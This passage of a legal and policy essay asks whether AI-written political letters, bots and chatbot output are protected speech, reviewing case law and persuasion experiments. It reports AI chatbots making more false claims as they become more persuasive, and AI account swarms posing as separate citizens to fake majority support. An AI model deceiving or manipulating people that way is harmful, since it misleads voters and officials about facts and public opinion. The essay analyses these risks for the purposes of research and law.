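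There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on *Moody*. First, the Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly examined the challenge to each law as a whole, so it did not need its discussion of editorial choice to reach that result. Barthold concedes this but points out that the majority wrote the discussion to guide the lower courts. Second, the rule against rebalancing protects "the speech of some elements of our society", which assumes that somebody in society is speaking.

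Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, raised that difficulty in a separate opinion. If a platform's owners write a program to remove posts that support a particular candidate, the program carries out their choice. Barrett left open whether any human being makes an expressive choice when the owners tell an AI tool to remove anything "hateful" and leave it to decide what that means.

### Lessig on replicants

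Lessig (2021), in *The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants*, argues that the First Amendment should not cover the speech of sufficiently sophisticated machines, which he calls replicants. In passages that Salib quotes, Lessig accepts that there is "plenty of authority" for protecting speech whatever its source, and he does not claim that judges would naturally read the cases his way. He warns that an "unthinking application" of ordinary doctrine to AI could have profound consequences for democracy, and he wants judges to rethink the doctrine before they apply it.

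The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, summarizes his view in *What Would We Lose If Machines Had Legal "Speech"?*, which stresses that machines produce text without human intention or accountability. *The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023) partly supports his worry. It describes how cases about corporations and advertising detached the doctrine from human speakers and listeners, and how First Amendment claims are now being made on behalf of robocalls and social media bots.

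Lessig's test would produce odd results for political advocacy. A crude bot that posts "Vote No" 20,000 times would stay protected because it is not sophisticated, while a system that wrote a reasoned letter about the same ballot measure might lose protection because it is. Lessig could reply that the crude bot is protected because it repeats words a person wrote. But then his test would depend on human authorship, and he would have to say how much is enough.

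Barthold thinks nobody can say how much a speaker must know about a work's content for the First Amendment to protect it. Jackson Pollock did not know where each splash of paint would land, and a librarian does not know every opinion on the shelves, yet the First Amendment protects both the painting and the library. The Pollock example works less well than Barthold supposes, because Pollock could look at the finished canvas before he let anyone else see it, whereas a sponsor of mass advocacy might send 20,000 letters without reading them.

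### Salib's argument that nobody is communicating

Salib thinks existing law already gives the right result. The law protects a message as speech only when somebody with First Amendment rights is communicating through it, and he argues that nobody communicates through a modern AI system's output.

A developer is not communicating through its model's output, because it built the model to say nearly anything. By contrast, the designer of a video game about a totalitarian border post selects scenes that convey her message, and someone who builds a pro-Trump bot makes sure that it posts praise of Trump. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers presumably have no message to convey. Training a model to be polite does not make its output the developer's speech, just as a mother who teaches her child to be kind has not herself said "I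 love Aunt Jennifer" when the child says it.

The user is usually not the speaker either, because she wants words she does not already have. Salib imagines Amber asking her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo. Betty's poem, which GPT-4 actually wrote, mentions cream, which is not in the traditional recipe, and nobody would say that Amber had made the mistake. The company that owns the AI cannot count as the speaker instead, because a company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it.

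Salib's argument suits his aim of making room for safety rules, such as a ban on models giving out recipes for chemical weapons. It is much less useful to a state that wants to limit political letters, because he makes an exception for text that somebody adopts. A user who asks for a political slogan, reviews it and posts it has made it her own speech. Unlike the chemical weapons rule, which applies when the model generates the text, a rule against flooding a senator's office applies when somebody sends it, and by then a person may well have adopted it.

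The pro-Trump bot example also supports the sponsor's claim that the speech is protected. Salib accepts that the bot's builder is speaking even if she does not choose the exact wording of every post, as long as she fixes the message in advance. Many AI letter campaigns fit that description. Salib doubts that anyone could hold a language model to one message, but he was writing about systems like GPT-4, and current models follow detailed instructions far more closely.

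Where nobody adopts the output, Salib still gives it some protection as something that Americans may want to hear. He bases the level of protection mainly on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government refused entry to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The Supreme Court accepted that the academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing him, but it upheld the refusal without applying strict scrutiny. Sunstein thinks the case is really about immigration. Salib replies with two others:

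- In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), also an immigration case, the Court gave strong protection to the words of a union organiser whom the government wanted to deport. The organiser was already in the United States and so had rights as a speaker.
- In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), which had nothing to do with immigration, the Court let California refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. The prisoners had lost the right to give such interviews, so only the journalists' interest in hearing them remained.

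The cases fit Salib's theory, but judges tend to defer to officials about borders and prisons anyway. *Lamont* fits less well, because the American reader won even though the people who published *Peking Review* were in China and had no more constitutional rights than the Belgian.

*Kleindienst* is also an uncomfortable precedent for political speech, because the law it upheld excluded people for advocating communism. If courts gave AI-written letters no more protection than that, Congress might be able to block letters for one cause and allow letters for another. The digital rights group EFF warned in 2025 that without First Amendment protection for chatbot output, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. Salib says that lawmakers' discretion would have limits, but *Kleindienst*, his leading case, allowed roughly this kind of discrimination.

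### A citizen, a consultant and an agent

The disagreement is easier to judge case by case. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay proposes a test between the two positions, borrowed from the US Copyright Office's approach to AI-made works. Under this test, protection would depend on how much a person contributed to the expression and how predictably the output followed from that contribution.

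Suppose a retired teacher asks a chatbot for a letter opposing a school closure, rewrites half of it and emails it to the mayor. Nearly everyone would consider her letter protected speech. In Sunstein's terms, she is using AI as an instrument, and in Salib's terms, she has adopted the text. The Knight essay's reasoning would cover her letter too, since the essay endorses a journalist's use of AI to tighten her own draft.

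The teacher's position is weaker if the state regulates the chatbot instead, for example by requiring it to refuse to write political letters. She would still have the right to write to the mayor, but without the help she wanted. Salib says that a rule about what new text an AI may propose to a co-author does not regulate the co-author's speech. The requirement would therefore face a more lenient test than a law against sending such letters.

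Suppose a consultant orders 20,000 variants of one letter. The consultant has chosen the cause, the main arguments and the audience, and Lamo and Calo would protect the letters. Barthold could also cite *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade even though they had combined many voices without editing them. Salib's answer is less certain, because in his examples of adoption someone reads the words before deciding to publish them, and the consultant may not have read most of the letters.

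Somebody reading 250 words a minute would need 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to read all 6 million words of the letters. Paying readers $20 an hour would cost $8,000, more than four times the estimated $1,760 cost of generating the letters with AI. But if 20,000 members of a tenants' union each checked the letter going out under their own name, each would spend little more than a minute. A rule that protects only text that somebody has read would therefore cost a sponsor without supporters some money but require almost nothing of a real movement.

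The Knight essay would presume that nobody is speaking when output appears faster than people could meaningfully oversee it. A platform could rebut the presumption by showing that its system followed detailed editorial criteria and that the platform audited the results. A consultant who wrote a precise brief and checked a sample of the letters could make a similar argument. This seems fairer than requiring ten weeks of reading, but courts would have to decide how large a sample is enough, and the consultant would have no reason to send fewer letters.

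The sponsor's claim to protection is weakest when an agent chooses its own arguments and targets. The Knight essay describes somebody who gives an AI system a single instruction, to take down all politicians who want to regulate AI. Under the essay's argument, the output would not be protected as speech. Salib would probably agree, since no person has considered the particular messages, and this is the kind of machine that worries Lessig. Lamo and Calo's claim that a person's distance from the output does not matter would still protect it, but that claim looks strained when the sponsor may not know which politicians the agent attacked or why.

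But a person did choose the political goal. A state that banned agents from campaigning but let them sell shoes would be singling out political content, and courts would expect it to justify the distinction.

### What courts have held

The ruling both camps discuss most is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son took his own life. He had talked for months with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output and its users' right to receive it.

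Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, accepted part of the argument. She held that the company could assert its users' rights, just as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert its customers' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters, which the First Amendment protects, and Conway wanted to know how they were alike. She wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. She found Barrett's question in *Moody* instructive and thought the chatbot was closer to the AI tool that determines what is hateful without human direction.

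Barthold calls the ruling wrong, and the free speech group FIRE argued in a brief that it broke with a well-established First Amendment tradition. Both sides sometimes overstate what the ruling decided. *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that Conway's refusal reflected the early stage of the case, and that she let the defective-design claims proceed without ruling that output can never be speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

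Other judges have hinted at both answers. The law firm Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts *Garcia* with a Georgia state court ruling suggesting that chatbot output could be expressive speech. Barthold complains that the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court and a North Carolina court also built on Barrett's opinion in 2025, treating her questions as conclusions. Those two cases were about social media, not letters that a sponsor had a language model write.

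The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a machine cannot be an author under copyright law. The Knight essay takes this as a model for the First Amendment. But refusing copyright in an AI-generated picture doesn't stop anyone from looking at it, while refusing free speech protection to an AI-generated pamphlet may allow the government to keep people from reading it.

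### What stays protected if the output is not

A court that accepted Salib's whole argument would still have trouble upholding a cap on AI-written letters. Suppose a state made it an offence to pay for more than 500 of them in a campaign. Even if the letters were nobody's speech, the law would punish the sponsor for spending money to reach an audience. *Buckley* protects that spending, and *Citizens United* extended the protection to companies. The sponsor would not need to prove that it had written or read any of the letters.

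The Supreme Court has often protected people who deal in unprotected material. In *Smith v. California* (1959), Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller for possessing an obscene book. The First Amendment did not protect the book, but the Court struck down the city's ordinance because booksellers who were liable for every book on their shelves would stock fewer lawful ones. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), it overturned a man's conviction for keeping obscene films at home. States can still restrict obscenity itself, and in Salib's view they could restrict some AI output directly. But if a rule scared AI companies into refusing all political work, the retired teacher would lose their help along with the consultant, and both of them, and their readers, could cite *Smith* against it.

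Tim Wu's *Machine Speech* (2013) suggests a different distinction, which would let the state regulate the functional side of communication. A mass mailing makes an argument, but it also increases the number of letters received, and a state might say that it is regulating only the number. But petition organisers also want a large number, and that number is part of their message. The state would have to explain why it treats 20,000 AI-written letters from 20,000 willing people as functional but 20,000 signatures on a petition as an expression of opinion.

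A state would also have to give a reason for its limit, even under the lenient test that Salib draws from *Kleindienst* and *Pell*. The obvious reason is that the volume of speech gives officials a false idea of public support, so the state would again be relying on the distortion argument, though it would need less evidence. Salib wonders whether the rule against equalising speech can survive AIs that make endless cheap copies of themselves to run influence campaigns. He raises this as a difficulty with giving AIs their own rights, and it does not follow that government may equalise the speech of people who use AIs.

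*Pell* offers a precedent of sorts for worrying about disproportionate influence. California said that press interviews gave a few prisoners a "disproportionate degree of notoriety and influence" inside the prison, which led to disciplinary problems, and the Court accepted this as a good enough reason to restrict them. The reasoning is a little like *Austin*'s, but a legislature has no authority to manage how much influence voters have over one another, as a prison does with inmates.

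## The case for targeting invented supporters and leaving volume alone

Some writers would allow any number of letters, provided that the person named on each one exists and agreed to send it. On this view, a sponsor may say as much as it likes in its own name and may help any number of willing people write in theirs, but it may not invent people or use real people's names without their consent.

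### Who holds this view

Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge comes closest to making this case. Writing in ProMarket (2021), he criticised a draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. The draft grouped comments that real people send by clicking a button with comments that companies file under stolen names. Feld argues that if millions of people each think a policy is worth a click, an agency has learned something, and that anyone who adds fake names is falsifying the data. He was not neutral, since his group had campaigned to defend mass comments.

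The final recommendation, ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*, separately defines the three types of comments in its title. It also recommends that agencies "welcome" identical comments filed as one comment with many signatures, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*.

The best-known phrase, "counterfeit people," comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used it for AI systems that pass for human. In a 2023 *Atlantic* essay, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length, he called for a ban on making or "passing along" such systems. He wanted AI output to carry a watermark like the pattern that protects banknotes, with "horrific penalties" for disabling it. Marcus (2026), in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, renewed the call and added that chatbots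 should not use the first person at all.

Dennett and Feld object to different things. Dennett's ban would cover a chatbot that poses as a human friend and persuades a single voter, which doesn't affect how many people seem to agree. Feld's objection covers forged comments, even those typed by hand. The argument about apparent support depends on Feld's objection. Marcus's rule would go further than either, since it would forbid a chatbot to write "I am an AI", which deceives nobody.

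### Paid petitioners and false signatures

Most of the legal case rests on two Supreme Court rulings on petitions. In 1984 a group in Colorado wanted voters to exempt trucking companies from regulation by the state's utilities commission. It needed 46,737 signatures within six months to put the question on the ballot. The group wanted to pay people to collect them, which was a felony in Colorado. The state said the ban helped ensure that a measure had enough grass-roots support to deserve a vote.

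In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down Colorado's ban on paying people to circulate petitions. Justice Stevens, who later dissented in *Citizens United*, wrote that the signature requirement already protected the state's interest in grass-roots support, since a measure needed enough valid signatures however its backers found the signers. Paying petitioners meant that more people heard the argument, and Stevens refused to let Colorado restrict the speech of those who could afford to pay. He also noted that the state separately punished anyone who forged a signature, lied about a petition or paid someone to sign.

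The last of those crimes, paying people to sign, complicates the position because a paid signer is a real person who has agreed to sign. Yet Stevens counted the rule against paying signers among the safeguards that made the wider ban unnecessary. A sponsor therefore has a right to pay people to collect signatures, but perhaps not to pay people to sign. Whether a state could also forbid paying people to send letters is less clear, because a letter to a senator, unlike a petition, cannot force a public vote.

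In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), Roberts, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, applied exacting scrutiny and held that states may generally release referendum petitions, because they have an important interest in finding forged, duplicate and mistaken signatures. Opponents of a Washington law on domestic partnerships, including same-sex ones, had submitted more than 137,000 signatures for a referendum that needed about 120,000 valid ones, then sued to stop the state from releasing the signers' names and addresses. Washington's officials ordinarily checked only 3 to 5 per cent of signatures, which on this petition would be fewer than 7,000. If the state releases the list, people can discover that someone forged their names, or that they signed because someone misdescribed the measure, a "bait and switch".

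Together, *Meyer* and *Doe* let a sponsor pay to find supporters and let the state check that those supporters are real. Neither case divided the justices as *Austin* did. Marshall joined *Meyer* two years before he wrote *Austin*, and Kennedy joined Roberts's opinion in *Doe* five months after writing the opinion that overruled *Austin*. A court could distinguish between finding supporters and inventing them without deciding whether Marshall or Kennedy was right about corporate money.

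Both cases, however, concerned an official count with a legal threshold, while 50,000 letters to a senator have no automatic legal effect. *Doe* also upheld the release of names, not a punishment for false ones. Washington's second justification, that voters should know who supports a petition, is much closer to a concern about apparent support, but Roberts declined to consider it.

### When government may punish a lie

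A state that wants to punish people for inventing supporters also has to deal with *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had won the Congressional Medal of Honor. A federal law made that lie a crime, but the U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three.

Kennedy, writing for four of the six, found no general exception to the First Amendment for false statements. The precedents that denied protection to lies had involved defamation, fraud or some other "legally cognizable harm", such as an invasion of privacy. The government argued that false claims dilute the value of real medals. Kennedy wanted proof of this, and noted that the press and the public had exposed Alvarez without a prosecutor's help. Forged letters similarly make officials discount real ones, but invented supporters are harder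 to expose. A reporter can look up who holds the Medal of Honor, but cannot easily show that no Jane Miller in a city of a million people wrote to the mayor.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Kagan, provided the other two votes. He applied intermediate scrutiny, because lies about easily checked facts contribute little to debate, and suggested that a narrower law might survive if it required the lie to be material or to cause specific harm. He also warned that officials could use a law against political lies selectively to punish their opponents. The closest comparison he found was trademark law, which stops sellers from confusing customers about who made a product. That comparison fits a forged letter better than a false claim to a medal, because the forged name misleads the recipient about where the letter came from.

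In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates, Inc.* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let Illinois proceed with a fraud claim against fundraisers for a Vietnam veterans' charity. The fundraisers kept 85 cents of every dollar they raised in the state but, according to the state, told one donor that at least 90 per cent went to the veterans. Illinois would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the fundraisers knowingly made a false statement of material fact, intended to mislead donors and succeeded in doing so.

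Illinois could sue over what the fundraisers said, but it could not have capped their fees. The justices had struck down limits on fundraising costs three times in the 1980s because high costs do not show that anybody lied. A cap on AI-written letters has the same flaw, because it would stop a tenants' union with 20,000 willing members but miss a consultant who forged 400 letters. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg added that merely failing to volunteer the fee is not fraud. By the same reasoning, a sponsor does not commit fraud merely by failing to mention that AI drafted a letter.

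### Is a false count a harm?

Neither *Alvarez* nor *Madigan* involved a lie about how many people agree with something. Whether such a lie causes the kind of harm that would justify restricting it depends mostly on who receives it.

Federal law already punishes material false statements to federal agencies, courts and Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains. Kennedy took care not to cast doubt on that law. The dispute is over whether forged mass comments are "material". According to the draft report for ACUS, mass comments do not affect what agencies decide, so a forged one is not material. In *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs* (2021), Michael Herz, one of the scholars who worked on the report, asks what thousands of near-identical comments add if rulemaking is not a referendum.

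Feld replies that political appointees and members of Congress do care how popular a proposal is, even if an agency's experts do not. His example is Jay Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal financial regulator, and in 2019 cited letters from ordinary Americans in support of a policy that corporate executives wanted. Bloomberg then contacted the supposed authors, and *The SEC Chair Touts 'Fishy' Comment Letters* (2019) reports what followed Bloomberg's story. Courts generally ask whether a false statement could have influenced a decision, not whether it did, which also favours Feld. Prosecution would still be difficult if the agency truly ignored the number of comments.

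The harm is much harder to identify when the audience is the general public. A voter who sees 5,000 fake posts and overestimates support for a new tax has not handed over any money, and no official process has gone wrong. Alvarez's lie to a public meeting looks more like those posts than like the fundraisers' calls. A law against invented supporters therefore has a better chance of being upheld if it covers messages to government rather than everything on social media.

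Charging people with using a false name, rather than with claiming a false total, would also help. Campaigns have always said things like "thousands of Ohioans agree", and a judge ruling on whether that was true would be deciding a political argument. Whether Jane Miller of 12 Elm Street sent a particular letter is the kind of easily checked fact Breyer had in mind.

### Four cases

The distinction looks simple, so it is worth trying on some awkward facts.

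Stolen names are the easiest case because the victim is identifiable and she is harmed whether or not any official believed the letter. Feld quotes one person whose name appeared on a fake comment in the 2017 net neutrality proceeding: "I'm sick to my stomach". Proving who knew about the fraud is difficult. According to the Federalist Society, the New York Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies funding the comment campaign had direct knowledge of it. A sponsor can hire a contractor and avoid asking where the names come from. Kennedy's opinion in *Alvarez* refers to "knowing or reckless" falsehoods, so a state could try to reach sponsors who ignored obvious warnings, but the allegation in *Madigan* was only of actual knowledge.

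A fictional persona doesn't use a real person's name, so the state has to rely on harm to the recipient. It also has to avoid punishing ordinary pseudonyms, which the right to speak anonymously often protects. Hamilton, Madison and Jay published *The Federalist* as "Publius", which if anything understated the number of writers. The problem arises when one sponsor signs 5,000 names and presents them as 5,000 separate citizens. A law could forbid only that, and still allow pen names and actors who play worried mothers in campaign advertisements. Kennedy assumed that even the law in *Alvarez* did not cover theatrical performances.

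Suppose instead that a real person clicks "send" without reading the letter. Feld would count her, and *Meyer* supports him. Colorado's petition forms carried a warning in red ink not to sign without reading the measure or a summary of it, but nothing in Stevens's opinion suggests that officials had to check whether signers had done so. Her understanding of what she was agreeing to matters more. If the button said "Protect our air" and the letter opposed a limit on pollution, the sponsor has carried out the bait and switch that Roberts described.

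AI complicates a supporter's consent because the system may write the letter after she clicks. It might add that her son has asthma when she has no son. She is real and agrees with the letter's position, but an official could easily give the invented detail more weight than her name. A sensible rule would treat her click as consent to the position and to any text she could have seen, but not to made-up facts about her life. It also wouldn't treat one click as consent to 12 differently worded letters.

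The last case is a real company that posts through 1,000 bots, each labelled "automated account run by Acme Energy". The company has invented no supporters, so on this view the posts are lawful even if they fill every discussion of energy policy in the state. But if the labels said only "AI-generated", readers could mistake the bots for a thousand citizens who each use a chatbot. A rule that required accounts to disclose only their use of AI could therefore satisfy Dennett and still leave readers with a false count of supporters. To correct that count, the label has to name the sponsor.

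### What the narrower rule leaves alone

People who share *Austin*'s worry can fairly object that this approach leaves most of the distortion untouched. Acme can still fill the discussion with labelled posts. It can also advertise for willing people and have AI write each of them a different letter, so that an organised campaign looks like 20,000 people deciding independently to write. Stanford Rewired's *Pandora's Bots* distinguishes bots' ability to amplify speech from their ability to assume false identities. It treats both as dangerous, the first for the same reason that Wu worries about flooding.

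Part of the reply is that requiring real senders makes letters more expensive for less popular causes. Suppose Acme wants 20,000 letters, it costs 5 cents to reach each person with an advertisement, and everyone who agrees with Acme clicks to send a letter. If one person in ten agrees, Acme has to reach 200,000 people, which costs $10,000. If one in a hundred agrees, it has to reach 2 million, which costs $100,000. In practice both figures would be higher, because most people who agree would not bother to click. If Acme can invent the senders, its costs don't depend on how many people agree.

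The rule therefore restores some connection between volume and support without requiring officials to decide how many letters a cause deserves. The connection remains loose because a richer sponsor can still reach more people. But *Buckley* and *Meyer* protect Acme's right to spend the money, so anyone who wants to limit that spending would need the Supreme Court to revive *Austin*.

The labelled bots are still a nuisance, but a voter who is tired of Acme can block its accounts. She has no reason to block accounts that she thinks belong to her neighbours.

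## Does AI-generated advocacy change what people believe, or what they think others believe?

Suppose 40 of every 100 people in a town support a new tax. If a chatbot persuades five more, support rises to 45, and those five are real supporters. Suppose instead that nobody changes their mind, but a few hundred invented residents praise the tax online, and people in the town come to think that 60 in 100 support it. Both results help the tax's backers, but only the second creates a gap between apparent and real support, which is what the revived distortion argument is about.

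Researchers have measured AI persuasion in great detail. There is much less evidence on false impressions of majority opinion, and a lot of it comes from experiments designed to study other questions.

### Chatbots that change minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with nearly 77,000 responses from adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models for nine minutes on average, and then rated the statement again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a fixed position on one of 707 issues, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Models moved opinion by 8.3 points when told simply to be as persuasive as they could, and by 10.6 when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. A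 month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Some participants in the same experiments only read a 200-word message, and their results may be more relevant to mass advocacy because letters and social media posts are not conversations. Talking to GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41 per cent, more persuasive than reading its message, so the message's effect was about seven points. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) also found that written messages worked, in three experiments with 4,829 people on subjects as polarised as an assault weapons ban.

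People are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. In experiments that Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The American sample was 2,306 people, all of whom knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100 after three rounds of messages. They put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. About a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later.

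The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the team recruited about 1,500 and 2,100 people, according to Scientific American. About one voter in ten there said the conversation had persuaded them to support the chatbot's candidate, compared with one in 25 in the United States, The Spokesman-Review reports. The biggest shift, which reached double digits, was on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had heard a great deal about Trump by late 2024 and probably much less about psychedelics. If that explains the difference, AI persuasion should matter most in the kind of contest at issue in *Bellotti*, a referendum on a subject few voters have thought about.

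### AI against champion debaters

A newer set of experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) arranged 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, without telling them whether the other party was human. The AI side included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human side included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

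The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than that. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did slightly worse than the debaters. In a separate test, the researchers gave participants £1 and asked how much of it they would give to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with a canvasser raised donations by about 7p, and a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by about 21p.

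In September 2026 the researchers questioned the participants again. Among those who answered about policy issues, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared for both. A sponsor who wants votes in November would therefore do better to start the conversations in October than in January, or would have to keep repeating them, though nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

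### More claims, and more false ones

AI seems to persuade mainly by saying a lot quickly. In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

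In the 2025 experiments, giving the model information about the participant so it could tailor its arguments added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average. Bigger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in computing power added only about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

The claims also became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, they rated 62 per cent of its claims as accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. The average chatbot in their tests made about one inaccurate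 claim per conversation.

The false claims seem to be a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. But in the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong.

These results are a reason to worry about the quality of political argument. They are not evidence about how much public support a position appears to have, because a voter who hears 37 claims from one chatbot has no reason to think that 37 people agree with the chatbot.

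### From a paid survey to a phone

The experiments paid people for their attention. In 2026 the typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would spend that long with a campaign unpaid. Outside an experiment, voters can ignore the message, and they also hear from the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a piece of digital content varies far more than its power to persuade each of them, so reach may matter more than persuasiveness.

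Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 2 per cent of them, or 20,000 people, have a conversation as long as those in the experiment. If each of them moves by the full 12.9 points, the average shift among everyone texted is about a quarter of a point. If the effect fades as it did in the experiment, less than a twentieth of a point is left after several months. With the two or three points that Lin and colleagues found for presidential candidates, the average shift would start at about a twentieth of a point. The 2 per cent is a guess, and the results rise or fall in proportion to it.

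*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reported in July that campaigns were using bots taught to sound like a candidate to hold personalised text conversations with voters. American campaigns send billions of texts in each election cycle, but that figure covers every kind of political text and doesn't show how many people reply to a bot. A bot that texts as the candidate may mislead a voter about whether a person is typing, but it doesn't give a false impression of how many other voters support the candidate.

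Distrust can reduce the effect too. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT, and found that it persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. Knowing that a machine wrote something seems to matter less. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, describes an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans in which messages moved opinion by almost ten points whether or not they were labeled as written by AI, even though most participants believed the labels. This is reasonable, since the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, but a reader who uses posts to estimate how many people agree has more reason to care who wrote them.

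### More signatures from the same supporters

When a chatbot persuades someone to sign a petition, it also adds to the apparent support for the petition's cause. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants who agreed had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with the chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second, which used different persuasion strategies.

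The chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Using factual arguments about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign, although it still increased signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who had supported the cause before the conversation.

If 1,000 people had the conversation, the petition would gain nearly 200 signatures while opinion among those people changed much less. An official who read the added signatures as growing support for the cause would be mostly wrong, even if every signer was real and willing, so checking names would not solve the problem. Human petitioners have always had this effect, and *Meyer v. Grant* protects a sponsor's right to pay them. Restricting the chatbots is also harder to justify because the people who signed did support the petition.

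### The theory of the false majority

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument about false majorities. It defines a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different voices, adjust to how people and platforms respond, and need little human supervision. Older botnets were fairly easy to catch because they repeated the same text on a schedule. In a swarm, one account could pose as a nurse who complains about parking and another as a retired welder who posts about football, and both could eventually adopt the same view of a tax.

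The argument is that the accounts like one another's posts and spread a view through communities that do not normally talk to each other. People in each community see what look like independent supporters, so they conclude that the view has wide support. They then move their own opinions toward this apparent norm, and Schroeder and colleagues think that people rely on such norms more than on evidence. Independence matters because the errors of people who judge separately tend to cancel out, which is why a crowd's average guess is often good. A thousand accounts controlled by one operator add no more information than a single account, but readers treat them as a thousand opinions.

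Schroeder and colleagues describe these claims as conditional, depending partly on how platforms rank and reward posts. They also discuss the most obvious counterevidence, Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They answer that the operation was slow and expensive because people ran it by hand. AI would remove that limit, but it would not by itself change who sees the posts. If the Russian accounts mostly reached people who already liked such material, a swarm that wrote a hundred times as much could end up showing it to the same 1 per cent. To reach more people, the swarm would have to get into other communities, and evidence is most needed on whether it could.

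The Russian result also doesn't show whether users came to misjudge what other Americans thought, because it covers only the users' own opinions and whether they voted.

### Experiments on what people think others think

Psychologists call a belief about other people's beliefs a second-order belief. Several experiments show that these beliefs can change, though the experiments' designs differ from the situation Schroeder and colleagues describe.

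The closest evidence comes from a study of comments under a blog post on climate change. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues found that supportive comments made readers think that more of the blog's readers agreed with the post, and made them more likely to agree themselves, according to PsyPost's *Comment threads can influence climate change attitudes by altering perceived consensus*. Critical comments had the opposite effects. The comments directly affected beliefs about climate change only among people who read the thread carefully, but they also had an indirect effect by changing what people took to be the majority view. This indirect effect is most of the mechanism in the swarm theory. However, the study measured the perceived majority among the blog's commenters, and someone can correctly judge that most of them are sceptics while knowing that most of the country is not.

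*Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It* comes closer to addressing beliefs about the public, with experiments on 6,273 Americans. False information changed both what participants believed and what they thought others believed. This matters for the legal argument because it shows that content alone can distort apparent support. One false story from one account might be enough to do this, and a limit on the number of messages would not prevent it.

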